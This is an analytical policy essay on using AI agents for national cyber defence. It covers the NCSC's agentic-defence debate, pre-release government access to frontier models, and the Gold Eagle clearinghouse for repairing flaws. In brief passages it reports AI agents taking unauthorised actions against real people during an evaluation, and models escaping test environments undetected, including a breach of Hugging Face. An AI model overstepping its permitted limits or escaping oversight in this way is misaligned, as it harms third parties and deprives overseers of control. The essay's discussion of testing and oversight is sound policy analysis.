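An agent that could repair systems on its own might install the patch on day 41. That would remove the flaw for good, but it would skip the hospital's tests. If the patch clashes with the records system, doctors cannot open their patients' files.

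Blocking looks attractive in this example because it gives defenders time with little disruption, since nobody has a legitimate reason to send what the attacker sends. It is harder to block an intruder who logs in with a doctor's stolen password, because the intruder looks much like the doctor.

### Chismon's objection

One of the most detailed arguments against relying on such agents comes from inside the NCSC. On 21 September 2026 Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, published *One does not simply defend agentically*, a blog post on what stops defenders from using AI as freely as attackers do. It begins with a maxim by the security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political.

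Chismon's first point is that attackers get clear feedback. They can see whether an exploit works or whether malicious software "calls home" to them, so an AI agent can try something, see the result and try again thousands of times. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that defence often lacks such a signal. If a hospital changes its firewall rules and then has a month without incidents, the change may have stopped an attack, or perhaps nobody attacked.

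His second point is that a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a defender's mistake can disrupt live systems that the organisation depends on. A bad patch can cut off remote access, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that took down their IT, except that they would have someone to blame for the botched defence.

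Even a low error rate produces many mistakes on a busy network. Suppose a hospital's computers make two million connections a day, and 20 of them belong to an attack. A very good agent catches all 20 and wrongly blocks only one harmless connection in 10,000. That is about 200 harmless connections blocked a day, ten for every malicious one, and any of them might be carrying a blood test result. An attacker's agent can be far less reliable, because it gets in even if 99 of its exploits fail and one works.

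AI agents also can't control most of what delays defenders. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, repeats Chismon's examples: getting money to replace an ageing server, persuading whoever runs a system to find time for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. A manager still has to accept the risk of a change that an agent prepares.

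Attack and defence differ less than the maxim suggests, because attackers also lack a clear signal for some of their work. One of Chismon's own examples of an attacker's problem is avoiding detection, and an intruder who sees no reaction cannot tell whether the defenders have missed the break-in or are quietly watching.

Pairing red agents, which attack, with blue agents, which defend, also gives defenders feedback they otherwise lack. The blue agent makes a change, and the red agent repeats its attack. If the attack now fails and the hospital's systems still pass their tests, the change has worked. However, this method misses any attack that the red agent does not try, and it will not detect that a change has broken the link to the blood bank unless someone has written a test for that link.

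Chismon does not reject Cyber Shield, but he thinks agentic defence will take "time, effort, and research". The NCSC intends to publish a research agenda on the unsolved problems. Meanwhile, Chismon wants organisations to start with low-risk uses and to keep improving their security in the traditional way.

### Chismon's five tests

Chismon proposes judging the risk of automating a task by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies those words, in their ordinary sense, to two uses of AI. The first AI summarises threat reports for analysts, which is one of Chismon's examples of a low-risk use. The second watches a hospital's network and blocks any traffic it judges hostile.

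| Test | Summarising threat reports | Blocking traffic at a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: how many systems can it affect? | None directly, as it only writes text | Every device whose traffic it can block |
| Impact: how bad could a mistake be? | An analyst overlooks or misjudges a threat | Scans, test results or drug orders do not arrive |
| Criticality: how much depends on those systems? | Little, if analysts keep their other sources | Patients' treatment |
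| Predictability: can people foresee what it will do? | Partly, as it may omit or invent details, but analysts can check the originals | Less, as a new scanner or a busy night can look like an attack |
| Reversibility: can people undo a mistake? | Yes, by correcting the summary | Staff can lift the block, but cannot recover a delayed diagnosis |

The summariser does well on most of the tests, although a bad summary could still do harm if analysts stopped reading the originals. The hospital agent does badly on all five. Its designers could improve its results by limiting it to blocking traffic from outside the hospital, exempting the machines that keep patients alive, and making each block expire after ten minutes unless a person renews it. They could also run it for several months so that it only records what it would have blocked. The rule against long user names in the Gatehouse example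 would pass most of the tests, because it affects one program, its effects are easy to foresee, and staff can remove it in seconds.

Predictability is the hardest to improve by design. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive, so the incident is weak evidence of how a tightly restricted defensive agent would behave.

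A mistake by one hospital's agent affects that hospital, but if a shared national platform sends a faulty instruction to every agent, hundreds of hospitals could lose the same service within minutes. Something similar happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. No AI agent or attacker was involved. Sending each instruction to a few organisations first would reduce this risk, but it would also lose some of the speed that the system is meant to provide.

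The five tests measure the risk of acting but not the risk of waiting. Suppose ransomware starts to spread through the hospital at three in the morning and the person who can approve a block takes 40 minutes to answer the phone. An agent that disconnects the affected wards at once may delay some treatment, but if it waits, the hospital could lose every system it has. This is the best argument for letting an agent act alone in some emergencies. It applies only where the agent is very likely to be right about the attack and the hospital has agreed in advance which parts of its network the agent may cut off.

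### Whether defenders keep a structural advantage

Six weeks after Chismon's post, the NCSC wrote in its annual report that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" as AI changes cybersecurity. It argued that defenders own or operate the environment, so they can fit it with sensors, change it and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The agency added that this advantage "is not a given" and would require clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption.

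The two positions are consistent if the report describes what defenders could do and Chismon describes what they can safely do now. A hospital can, in principle, learn exactly which machines it has and what each should be doing, while an attacker has to discover this from outside. Chismon argues that most defenders cannot yet use this advantage to act automatically.

The report also suggests a partial answer to his objection about feedback. Suppose a hospital decides that its MRI scanner may exchange data only with the image archive. If the scanner tries to reach a server abroad, an agent doesn't have to guess whether this is hostile, because the hospital has already forbidden the connection. Defining acceptable behaviour gives defenders the kind of clear signal that attackers already have. This works best for machines with narrow jobs, such as scanners and pumps, and much less well for a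 doctor's laptop.

But the NCSC is too confident about the present. Its claim relies on defenders' ability to change their environment, and Chismon's examples of budgets, patching windows and approvals all prevent them from changing it. Many defenders also don't fully control their environment. The MRI scanner's manufacturer may forbid the hospital to alter its software, and a hospital with no complete list of its machines cannot say how each should behave. The word "remain" implies that defenders have the advantage today, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's own account of attackers breaking in through familiar weaknesses.

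The advantage also belongs to whoever runs the network. The NCSC does not own a hospital's scanner or know which ward can spare it for an hour. An AI agent supplied by the state can use that knowledge only if the hospital provides it. This is a practical reason, apart from any legal one, to leave owners in control.

### Consent, liability and privacy

Consent is simplest when a scanner looks only at what an organisation shows to the whole internet. An agent working inside a private network needs the owner's permission, because British law makes it a crime to access a computer without authority. The NCSC's promise that owners will control the agents is consistent with this. Because nobody has to accept the NCSC's help, Cyber Shield will protect only the organisations that choose to join, and those may well be the ones that already take security seriously.

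Governments can act without the owners' consent in narrower circumstances. In April 2021 a US court allowed the FBI to delete programs that attackers had hidden on hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers to keep their access. The FBI tried to tell the owners afterwards. It did not patch the servers or search for other malicious software. The operation had a judge's approval, a fixed target and an end date, and an AI agent that makes thousands of decisions a day would have none of these.

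Even if a hospital genuinely agrees to let an agent block its traffic, the laboratory at the other end of a blocked connection may not have agreed. The hospital also needs to be able to switch the agent off quickly, without asking the NCSC or the supplier.

Liability is harder because Cyber Shield divides the work between several parties. Suppose the NCSC's intelligence wrongly lists the laboratory's internet address as hostile. A private supplier's agent blocks it overnight, under a setting the hospital chose, and a patient's urgent result arrives six hours late. The NCSC can say it only supplied information, the supplier can say its agent worked as designed, and the hospital can say it relied on a government service. Chismon wants a person to answer for each action, but when a system acts without approval, there may be nobody who made the decision.

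Contracts could settle part of this before any agent goes live. The government could compensate victims of errors in its own intelligence, suppliers could be liable for faults in their agents, and hospitals could be liable for the settings they choose. All three would need a reliable record of the data the agent received and the actions it took. The contracts would also have to cover cases where a hospital turns off automatic blocking and an attack then succeeds. If insurers or courts treated turning it off as negligence, hospitals would in practice have to use a system that was meant to be voluntary.

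An agent has to watch a network to defend it, which raises privacy concerns. It may see who logs in and when, which websites staff visit, file names and perhaps patients' records. The plans for Cyber Shield include generating and sharing insight from the agents' work, so some information would leave the organisation. The NCSC is part of an intelligence agency, and companies might be less frank with it if they suspected it of collecting intelligence through their defences.

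A careful design would keep most of the data with its owner. The hospital's agent could send the NCSC an attacker's internet address and a digital fingerprint of the malicious file, but no patient names or email text. An independent body could check that the agent sends nothing else. If the agent uses a model running on a company's servers, the hospital also needs to know what data goes there and how long the company keeps it.

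Attackers would have reason to target the agents themselves. Guidance on agentic AI from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies covers threats to such systems as well as risks from the systems' own behaviour. A blue agent needs wide permissions, so an attacker who took control of one could switch off a hospital's defences or block its traffic. An attacker who took control of the platform might be able to do the same to every organisation that had joined.

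## The view that agencies should work with AI developers before models are released

Supporters of this view want agencies to have access to frontier models before release. An agency can prepare for what a model can do only if it knows about the model, and the developer knows first. An agency that first sees a model on release day starts work at the same time as criminals, and it still has to write advice, contact software makers and wait for patches.

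### What an agency could do with early access

In May 2026, Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, called for the agency to work with AI developers, cloud providers, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure to "urgently find and fix the most consequential vulnerabilities" before adversaries could exploit them, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. This would not require CISA to test every model itself, but the agency would need access to any model it used to look for flaws.

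A month earlier, Kertai and Castro had made more detailed proposals in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. They argued that the US government had worked on securing AI systems themselves but had done little about attackers who use AI against ordinary software. They wanted agencies and developers to run joint environments for testing models in realistic attack scenarios, and to share early information about attack techniques that AI makes possible. They also asked Congress for a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits to help pay for using frontier models to find and fix flaws in critical or widely used systems.

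Joint testing makes sense because each side has knowledge the other lacks. The developer's staff know how to get the best out of the model, but they may never have seen the 15-year-old software that runs a hospital's laboratory, whereas the agency's staff have seen it after break-ins.

The value of a month of early access depends on how long repairs take. Suppose an AI developer gives CISA a model 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and on the fifth day the model finds the missing length check in Gatehouse. The maker needs 40 days to release a patch and the hospital needs 25 more to install it, so the hospital is safe on day 70. If the model is released publicly on day 31, criminals have 39 days to find and exploit the same flaw. If the developer instead gives the model only to selected software makers and infrastructure companies for the next two months, the hospital finishes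 installing the patch 20 days before the public release.

A month's notice before a model's release is more useful for preparation that doesn't have to wait for a patch. For example, CISA could learn that the model is unusually good at breaking into remote access programs, advise hospitals to take theirs off the internet, and have extra staff on duty in release week.

OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter on 27 August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

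### How the American framework works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Besides ordering a clearinghouse for flaws, he told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a voluntary framework for early access. They had 60 days, which the law firm Wiley Rein, in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), counts as a deadline of 1 August. The framework has five steps:

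1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's ability to attack computer systems. They also choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building reaches the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA's director, the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy in the White House) and others.
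4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The government gets at most 30 days, ending when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. In the Gatehouse example, 90 days would have covered the whole repair, while 30 days are enough only if the partners then have the model for some time before its public release.

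Access comes with conditions covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk. Developers have good reason to want these, since anyone who stole an unreleased model would gain both a valuable product and a means of attack. The conditions could also limit what an agency may tell the public when it has concerns about a model.

The president added that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A developer therefore breaks no rule under the order if it never asks for a decision, and it can still release a model that does alarmingly well on the secret tests.

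The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had agreements that let it test models before and after public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May and renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

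By mid-October the Trump administration said it had agreed on a framework for safety testing with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but it had not published the agreement (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

### How Britain divides the work

In Britain, AISI, part of the technology department, tests AI models and relies on developers' cooperation for early access. It measures what a model can do in an attack and whether its safeguards stop it from helping an attacker. The NCSC, the part of GCHQ that protects networks, judges what the findings mean for British organisations and advises them on how to respond. The ministers' open letter of April combined AISI's test of Mythos Preview with the NCSC's usual advice.

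AISI also works with its American counterpart. In *Letter to Commerce on CAISI*, the US congressman Ro Khanna (2026) writes that the two tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, and that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

The British division of work lets AI specialists do the testing and keeps them outside the intelligence agency, which makes it easier for them to publish results. It also means the two bodies have to share what they know. AISI might discover that a model is good at attacking the computers that control pumps, when only the NCSC knows which water companies use them. They have some practice at sharing information, having worked together on the pilot that scanned government source code.

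Under the American order, by contrast, the NSA leads on the decision and CISA advises the private companies, so the gap is between those two agencies.

### Who received Mythos Preview early

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eight weeks before the order, so the government had no framework for deciding who should have it. Roughly 50 large companies received the model to find and fix flaws, according to a hearing statement in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing*. The NSA also had it early, but CISA did not get it until around June.

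Earlier access might not have helped CISA much, because an agency also needs people who can run the model, read its findings and call the right software maker. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and Andersen joined the White House's early calls with technology companies but had little influence on the response, according to Axios.

The order partly addresses this problem by giving CISA a role in designing the framework. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations are the least likely to be on a developer's own list of partners.

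### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A much larger case of cooperation before release became public on 5 December. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps passwords, messages and payments private. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed, so organisations cannot remove them by correcting code and have to move to different algorithms.

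The companies wrote that they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or give exact discovery dates. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

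They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards several years from now, but now intend to do so in the first half of 2027.

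The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed them and that they affected some cryptography in current use. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The agency had already announced measures to support that move on 1 October, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*.

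The next day, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that its deadlines "aren't optional".

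This case is good evidence that early contact between developers and agencies can give defenders time. Organisations can start replacing the weak algorithms before anyone has published an attack on them. But the companies' own researchers made the discoveries, so the case supports early reporting by developers more than early testing by government.

The case also shows that secrecy makes findings harder for outsiders to check. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two earlier attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so they were safe to publish, and other researchers could check the work. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the HAWK attack takes a few hours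 against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone can run the code to confirm that it works. Outsiders cannot check the December findings this way and have to trust the companies and the agencies.

Without the details, outsiders also can't compare the timetables. The two companies know what they found and plan to finish by mid-2027. The NCSC allows even the highest-priority British systems three and a half years longer. The gap may be justified, because an AI company can update its own software more easily than a railway can replace its signalling equipment. But a bank's security chief can't tell from the public information which date is right for the bank.

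### Whether developers could withdraw

Critics of the American framework object that an agency cannot plan around access that a company is free to end. On 16 September a group of organisations wrote to the Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter, which asks for mandatory, independent audits. In June a witness named Ramzanali made a similar argument to the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), saying that no other field answers major safety and national security concerns with paperwork.

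The December disclosure is a partial answer, because two competing companies reported their findings although the order's framework did not require it. But reporting did the companies fairly little harm and advertised what their models could do. A finding that would delay a profitable release would be a harder test of their willingness to report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, which gave them reasons both to look responsible and to release models on time.

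Developers also cannot report incidents they have not noticed. Johnson writes that models may have escaped their test environments hundreds, and possibly tens of thousands, of times over months without OpenAI's staff detecting it. OpenAI itself reported a breach of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, that happened during one of its tests. In July, after that breach, ARI's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026) argued that the US government had only a "limited view" of what frontier models could do.

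Supporters can reply that the government has influence over developers even when cooperation is voluntary, because it is a large customer and can act against a model it fears. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how US government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. The possibility of similar action gives developers a strong reason to keep the government informed.

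Shutting down a model is too severe a penalty for a developer that hands it over a week late, and it also takes the model away from defenders. In August a group of senators asked the administration for a clear public framework that would give industry and allied countries confidence in American AI, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026). Agreed rules with modest penalties would make access more dependable than the threat of a shutdown does.

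### Whether agencies would come to depend on the companies

An agency that uses a company's model to defend its networks has a reason not to offend that company. Suppose CISA relies on a model to check government systems, and its testers find that the next version will readily help strangers write exploits. If CISA publishes a harsh warning, the developer might be slower to offer access to the version after that. Officials would understand this risk even if the developer made no threat.

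Testing also requires the developer's help. A model's abilities depend partly on the software around it and how much computing power it can use, which is one reason ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends reviewing developers instead of individual models. An agency that tests a model without the best tools may underestimate the model. If the agency borrows tools from the developer, it has to trust the developer to provide the best ones.

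Private testers face the same difficulty. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluator METR, told Congress in September that METR had investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI tightly controls access to its unreleased models. Johnson reports that testers may publish some findings, such as those on catastrophic risks, but that nondisclosure agreements keep them from discussing others. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies have chosen.

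In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes fixing the executive order by bringing in assessors that AI developers don't pay. She points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency would catch a mistake. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, such as MITRE's national security centre or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

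This would deal with much of the problem, although it would use up some of the 30 days. But the research centres depend on government money, so they would be better placed to contradict a developer than to contradict the NSA.

Political pressure is a separate risk. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Even a tester that doesn't depend on the companies could be pressured to approve a model that the White House wants on the market.

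### Whether secrecy favours the chosen companies

Early access is valuable. A bank that gets a new model two months before its rivals can repair its systems first, and a security company can build products on it. The order contains no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, and large companies with staff in Washington are more likely than a small software maker to know whom to ask.

On 9 September a coalition that included Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress, which seldom agree, asked the president to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could distort the market, "enable regulatory capture" and put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

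Developers also restrict access on their own. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's most powerful cyber abilities. If the government had no part in choosing who gets access, the developer would decide alone.

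Some secrecy is necessary. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and foreign agencies would learn which abilities worry the United States most. Wide access also increases the risk that a model reaches people who would misuse it. The *AI Discovered Vulnerability Coordination Letter* from Rep. Latta's office therefore lists identity checks, monitoring and rapid removal of access as important parts of any scheme to give defenders powerful models.

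But these arguments do not justify hiding the rules for choosing partners. The coalition accepted that the government might withhold some parts of the framework, and Liu's proposal shows how to publish the rest. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A company that maintains software used in thousands of hospitals could show that it qualified, and a rejected applicant could ask why.

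Test results are also becoming harder to see. Sen. Budd's office (2026) published a 30 June letter about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In August Khanna complained that CAISI was no longer publishing its results on how Chinese models can manipulate their output. If the findings stay secret, early testing will help the government and its partners, but everyone else will have to wait until a model's release to find out what it can do.

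### The senators' call for independent testing

In October 2026 two senators proposed a larger public role in testing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, first published her own six-point plan, which calls for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). On 13 October she and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

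The joint letter from Cantwell and Rounds is more cautious than Cantwell's own plan. According to the summary in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, the letter asks that CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories have the capacity to test models independently. CyberScoop, however, presented it as a call to mandate independent testing. Qualified outside testers would add to the government's work, and CAISSI would get the budget and expertise to keep up. The tests would cover attacks on computer systems, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts by models to escape their test environments.

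Independent testers with their own computers and staff would make agencies less dependent on the developers' word. But the testers would still need the models, and companies would not have to hand them over just because a laboratory could test them. Cantwell's plan would make testing compulsory. That could still fall short of the licensing that the president ruled out, if developers had to submit their models for tests but could release them whatever the results.

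On 17 November the two senators wrote to Clayton again (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They urged the government's Super Intelligence Task Force to bring together AI developers, CISA, NIST and operators of critical infrastructure. They wanted NIST to write standards for defensive AI agents, whose behaviour independent testers could verify and whose users would face audits. They also asked for a plan that assigns each agency its responsibilities and specifies the powers and resources it needs.

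Even compulsory testing in the United States would not cover a model that a Chinese company builds and releases in China. Khanna estimates that Chinese models may be only three to six months behind the leading American ones. Early access to American models is still useful because it can give agencies a few months' notice of what attackers may soon be able to do with Chinese ones.

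## The view that government should coordinate the repair of flaws found by AI

An agency that learns early what flaws an AI model can find still has to get them repaired, and most are in software the agency neither wrote nor runs. Supporters of this view want a government clearinghouse to coordinate the repairs. The United States launched one, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026.

### The case for a clearinghouse

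Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites this figure in *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026) to argue that organisations now find flaws faster than they can check, report and patch them.

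Some of that work is wasted because fifty companies with the same model will tend to scan the same popular software and find the same flaws, and each may send its own report. Meanwhile, perhaps nobody has scanned the little-known program that runs the pumps at a water plant. A coordinator could divide up the scanning to cover more software.

False reports add to the backlog, because people with little expertise can ask a model to find flaws and submit whatever it produces. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) found that this was a much bigger problem for open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, than for companies like Microsoft. One experienced researcher was ready to stop sending original work to programmes he had helped for a decade, because they could no longer tell him apart from people with no credibility.

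Nobody ranks all the flaws by the threat they pose. A finder knows about its own discoveries and a software maker about its own products, but neither can tell which of 10,000 flaws threatens the most hospitals. In 2021 attackers began to exploit a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected products because few makers of commercial software document the open-source code they use.

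Small operators might gain the most from a shared ranking. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that a clearinghouse could "level the playing field" for towns and local governments that can't look for flaws themselves.

### Who runs Gold Eagle

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse in section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which also set up the voluntary framework for early access to models. He told the Treasury to form it "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning, confirm flaws, prioritize repairs and help distribute patches.

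The Treasury houses and manages Gold Eagle, partly because large banks were among the first to use Mythos Preview. CISA helps to run it and connects it to CISA's existing disclosure programme. The Defense Department's part is less clear, because the administration has not described a separate daily task for it. Trump brought the department in through the director of the NSA, and the White House (2026) credits it with helping to detect exploits and respond to flaws faster.

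The White House also said that Gold Eagle uses the government's "existing authorities and resources". The clearinghouse therefore cannot order a software maker to write a patch or a hospital to install one, and the announcement promised no new money.

### How a report moves through the system

Suppose the missing length check is in a free login library. Two volunteers maintain the library, and Gatehouse and 11 other products include it. A bank finds the flaw while scanning its software with a frontier model.

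The bank can report it through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts and CISA sponsors. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the product and version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker needs and the tools the finder used. If the finder has one, it also asks for a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that the flaw is real. Finders can stay anonymous, though CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that this limits their part in later discussions.

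A form like this suits someone with one flaw to report. For a company with hundreds of AI findings, Gold Eagle adds software that takes in reports in bulk, tests whether they are valid and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). If four other companies have reported the same missing check, the volunteers should receive only one report.

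Engineers from industry and government then decide what to repair first. The flaw in the login library should rank high because a stranger can exploit it and 12 products contain it. The coordinators privately contact the two volunteers and the makers of the 12 products. The volunteers write a fix, perhaps with help from the engineers, and each maker builds the fix into its product and tests it.

If the volunteers published their fix first, attackers could use it to find the flaw and attack the 12 products before their makers had patched them. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* therefore aims for the agency, the makers and the finder to disclose the flaw at the same time. The hospital still has to install the patch, which took 25 days in the original example.

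### Participants and results

The administration has not named the companies or open-source groups that take part. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch that Anthropic said it would join, and a White House official said Mythos would be among the models used to look for flaws. Carnegie Mellon's institute is the only outside partner with a clearly described job.

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no figures. A month later, CISA published a fact sheet explaining the system's purpose. There still seems to be no public count of the flaws received, confirmed or repaired, so there is no good evidence yet that Gold Eagle has made any repair faster.

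Such evidence may be hard to produce later. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards on disclosing and handling flaws, urged the government in July to record repair rates and times before the programme got going. Otherwise, she wrote in her company's *Gold Eagle*, "nobody will know if it helped". A count of reports processed would not be enough, since makers might have fixed the same flaws without the programme.

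### The sceptics' case in August

Several experts explained their doubts to Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, saw "no need for the government to step in" and thought private companies were coordinating well. He pointed out that Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws, and wanted the government to restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with industry.

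Moussouris was less hostile, but doubted that Gold Eagle could prevent much duplicate scanning. It can coordinate only those who join, while researchers around the world will go on scanning whatever they like and reporting directly to maintainers. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

The benefit to volunteers depends heavily on how many finders take part. Suppose finders send 60 reports about the login library in one month. Half are false, and the other half describe the same five flaws. If all 60 go through Gold Eagle and the checks work perfectly, the volunteers receive five reports. If only 20 do, the volunteers still receive 40 directly and up to five more from Gold Eagle. At half an hour per report, that takes them up to 22.5 hours, compared with 30 hours without Gold Eagle.

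Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, thought worries about false reports were "probably a bit outdated" because organisations had become much better at telling real flaws from nonsense. That is probably true of companies with good models and trained staff, but less likely to be true of the strangers who send junk reports to volunteers. Those strangers also have little reason to use a government clearinghouse.

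Lorenc did see an important role for government in telling people about flaws and what to do about them. Officials know which industries criminals and foreign states are targeting, and can suggest other protections when an operator cannot patch an old industrial machine. His support for this role is more persuasive because his company runs a rival coordination project, which gave him a commercial reason to play down Gold Eagle.

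Staffing is a harder problem. Moussouris said that CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon group that handles the cases, lacked the money for enough analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months for review. The institute replied that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reached CERT/CC. Software can help with sorting, but someone still has to persuade 12 makers to agree on a release date, and the officials did not offer more analysts.

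Moussouris also doubts that a central body can set priorities for everyone. In her July article she argued that the answers to at least two of the four questions in CISA's June directive depend on the organisation. She overstates this, since CISA publishes answers to three of the four for every flaw in the CVE list. But a clearinghouse can't know that a bank runs the login library only on an isolated test machine, while a hospital's nurses depend on it every night. It can tell both that the flaw is dangerous, but each must decide what to repair first.

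### The load on volunteer maintainers

Cleaner reports would save maintainers time, but each real flaw would still need a fix. If Gold Eagle works well, it could send a small project reports of more real flaws than its volunteers can fix, with an implied government deadline. Volunteers have no contract with the banks and hospitals that use their code, and can stop responding to reports.

A senior official promised to "do everything we can" to support open-source maintainers, and officials said engineers from government and industry would help fix flaws. That could help a project with two volunteers a lot. The administration has not said how many engineers there are or how a project can ask for one.

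Moussouris wants governments to pay maintainers and to require companies that sell closed-source software to spend part of their profits on the open-source libraries they use. She also suggests making commercial software makers liable for flaws. These measures would require new spending or new law, so the executive order alone is not enough.

### The danger of a central store

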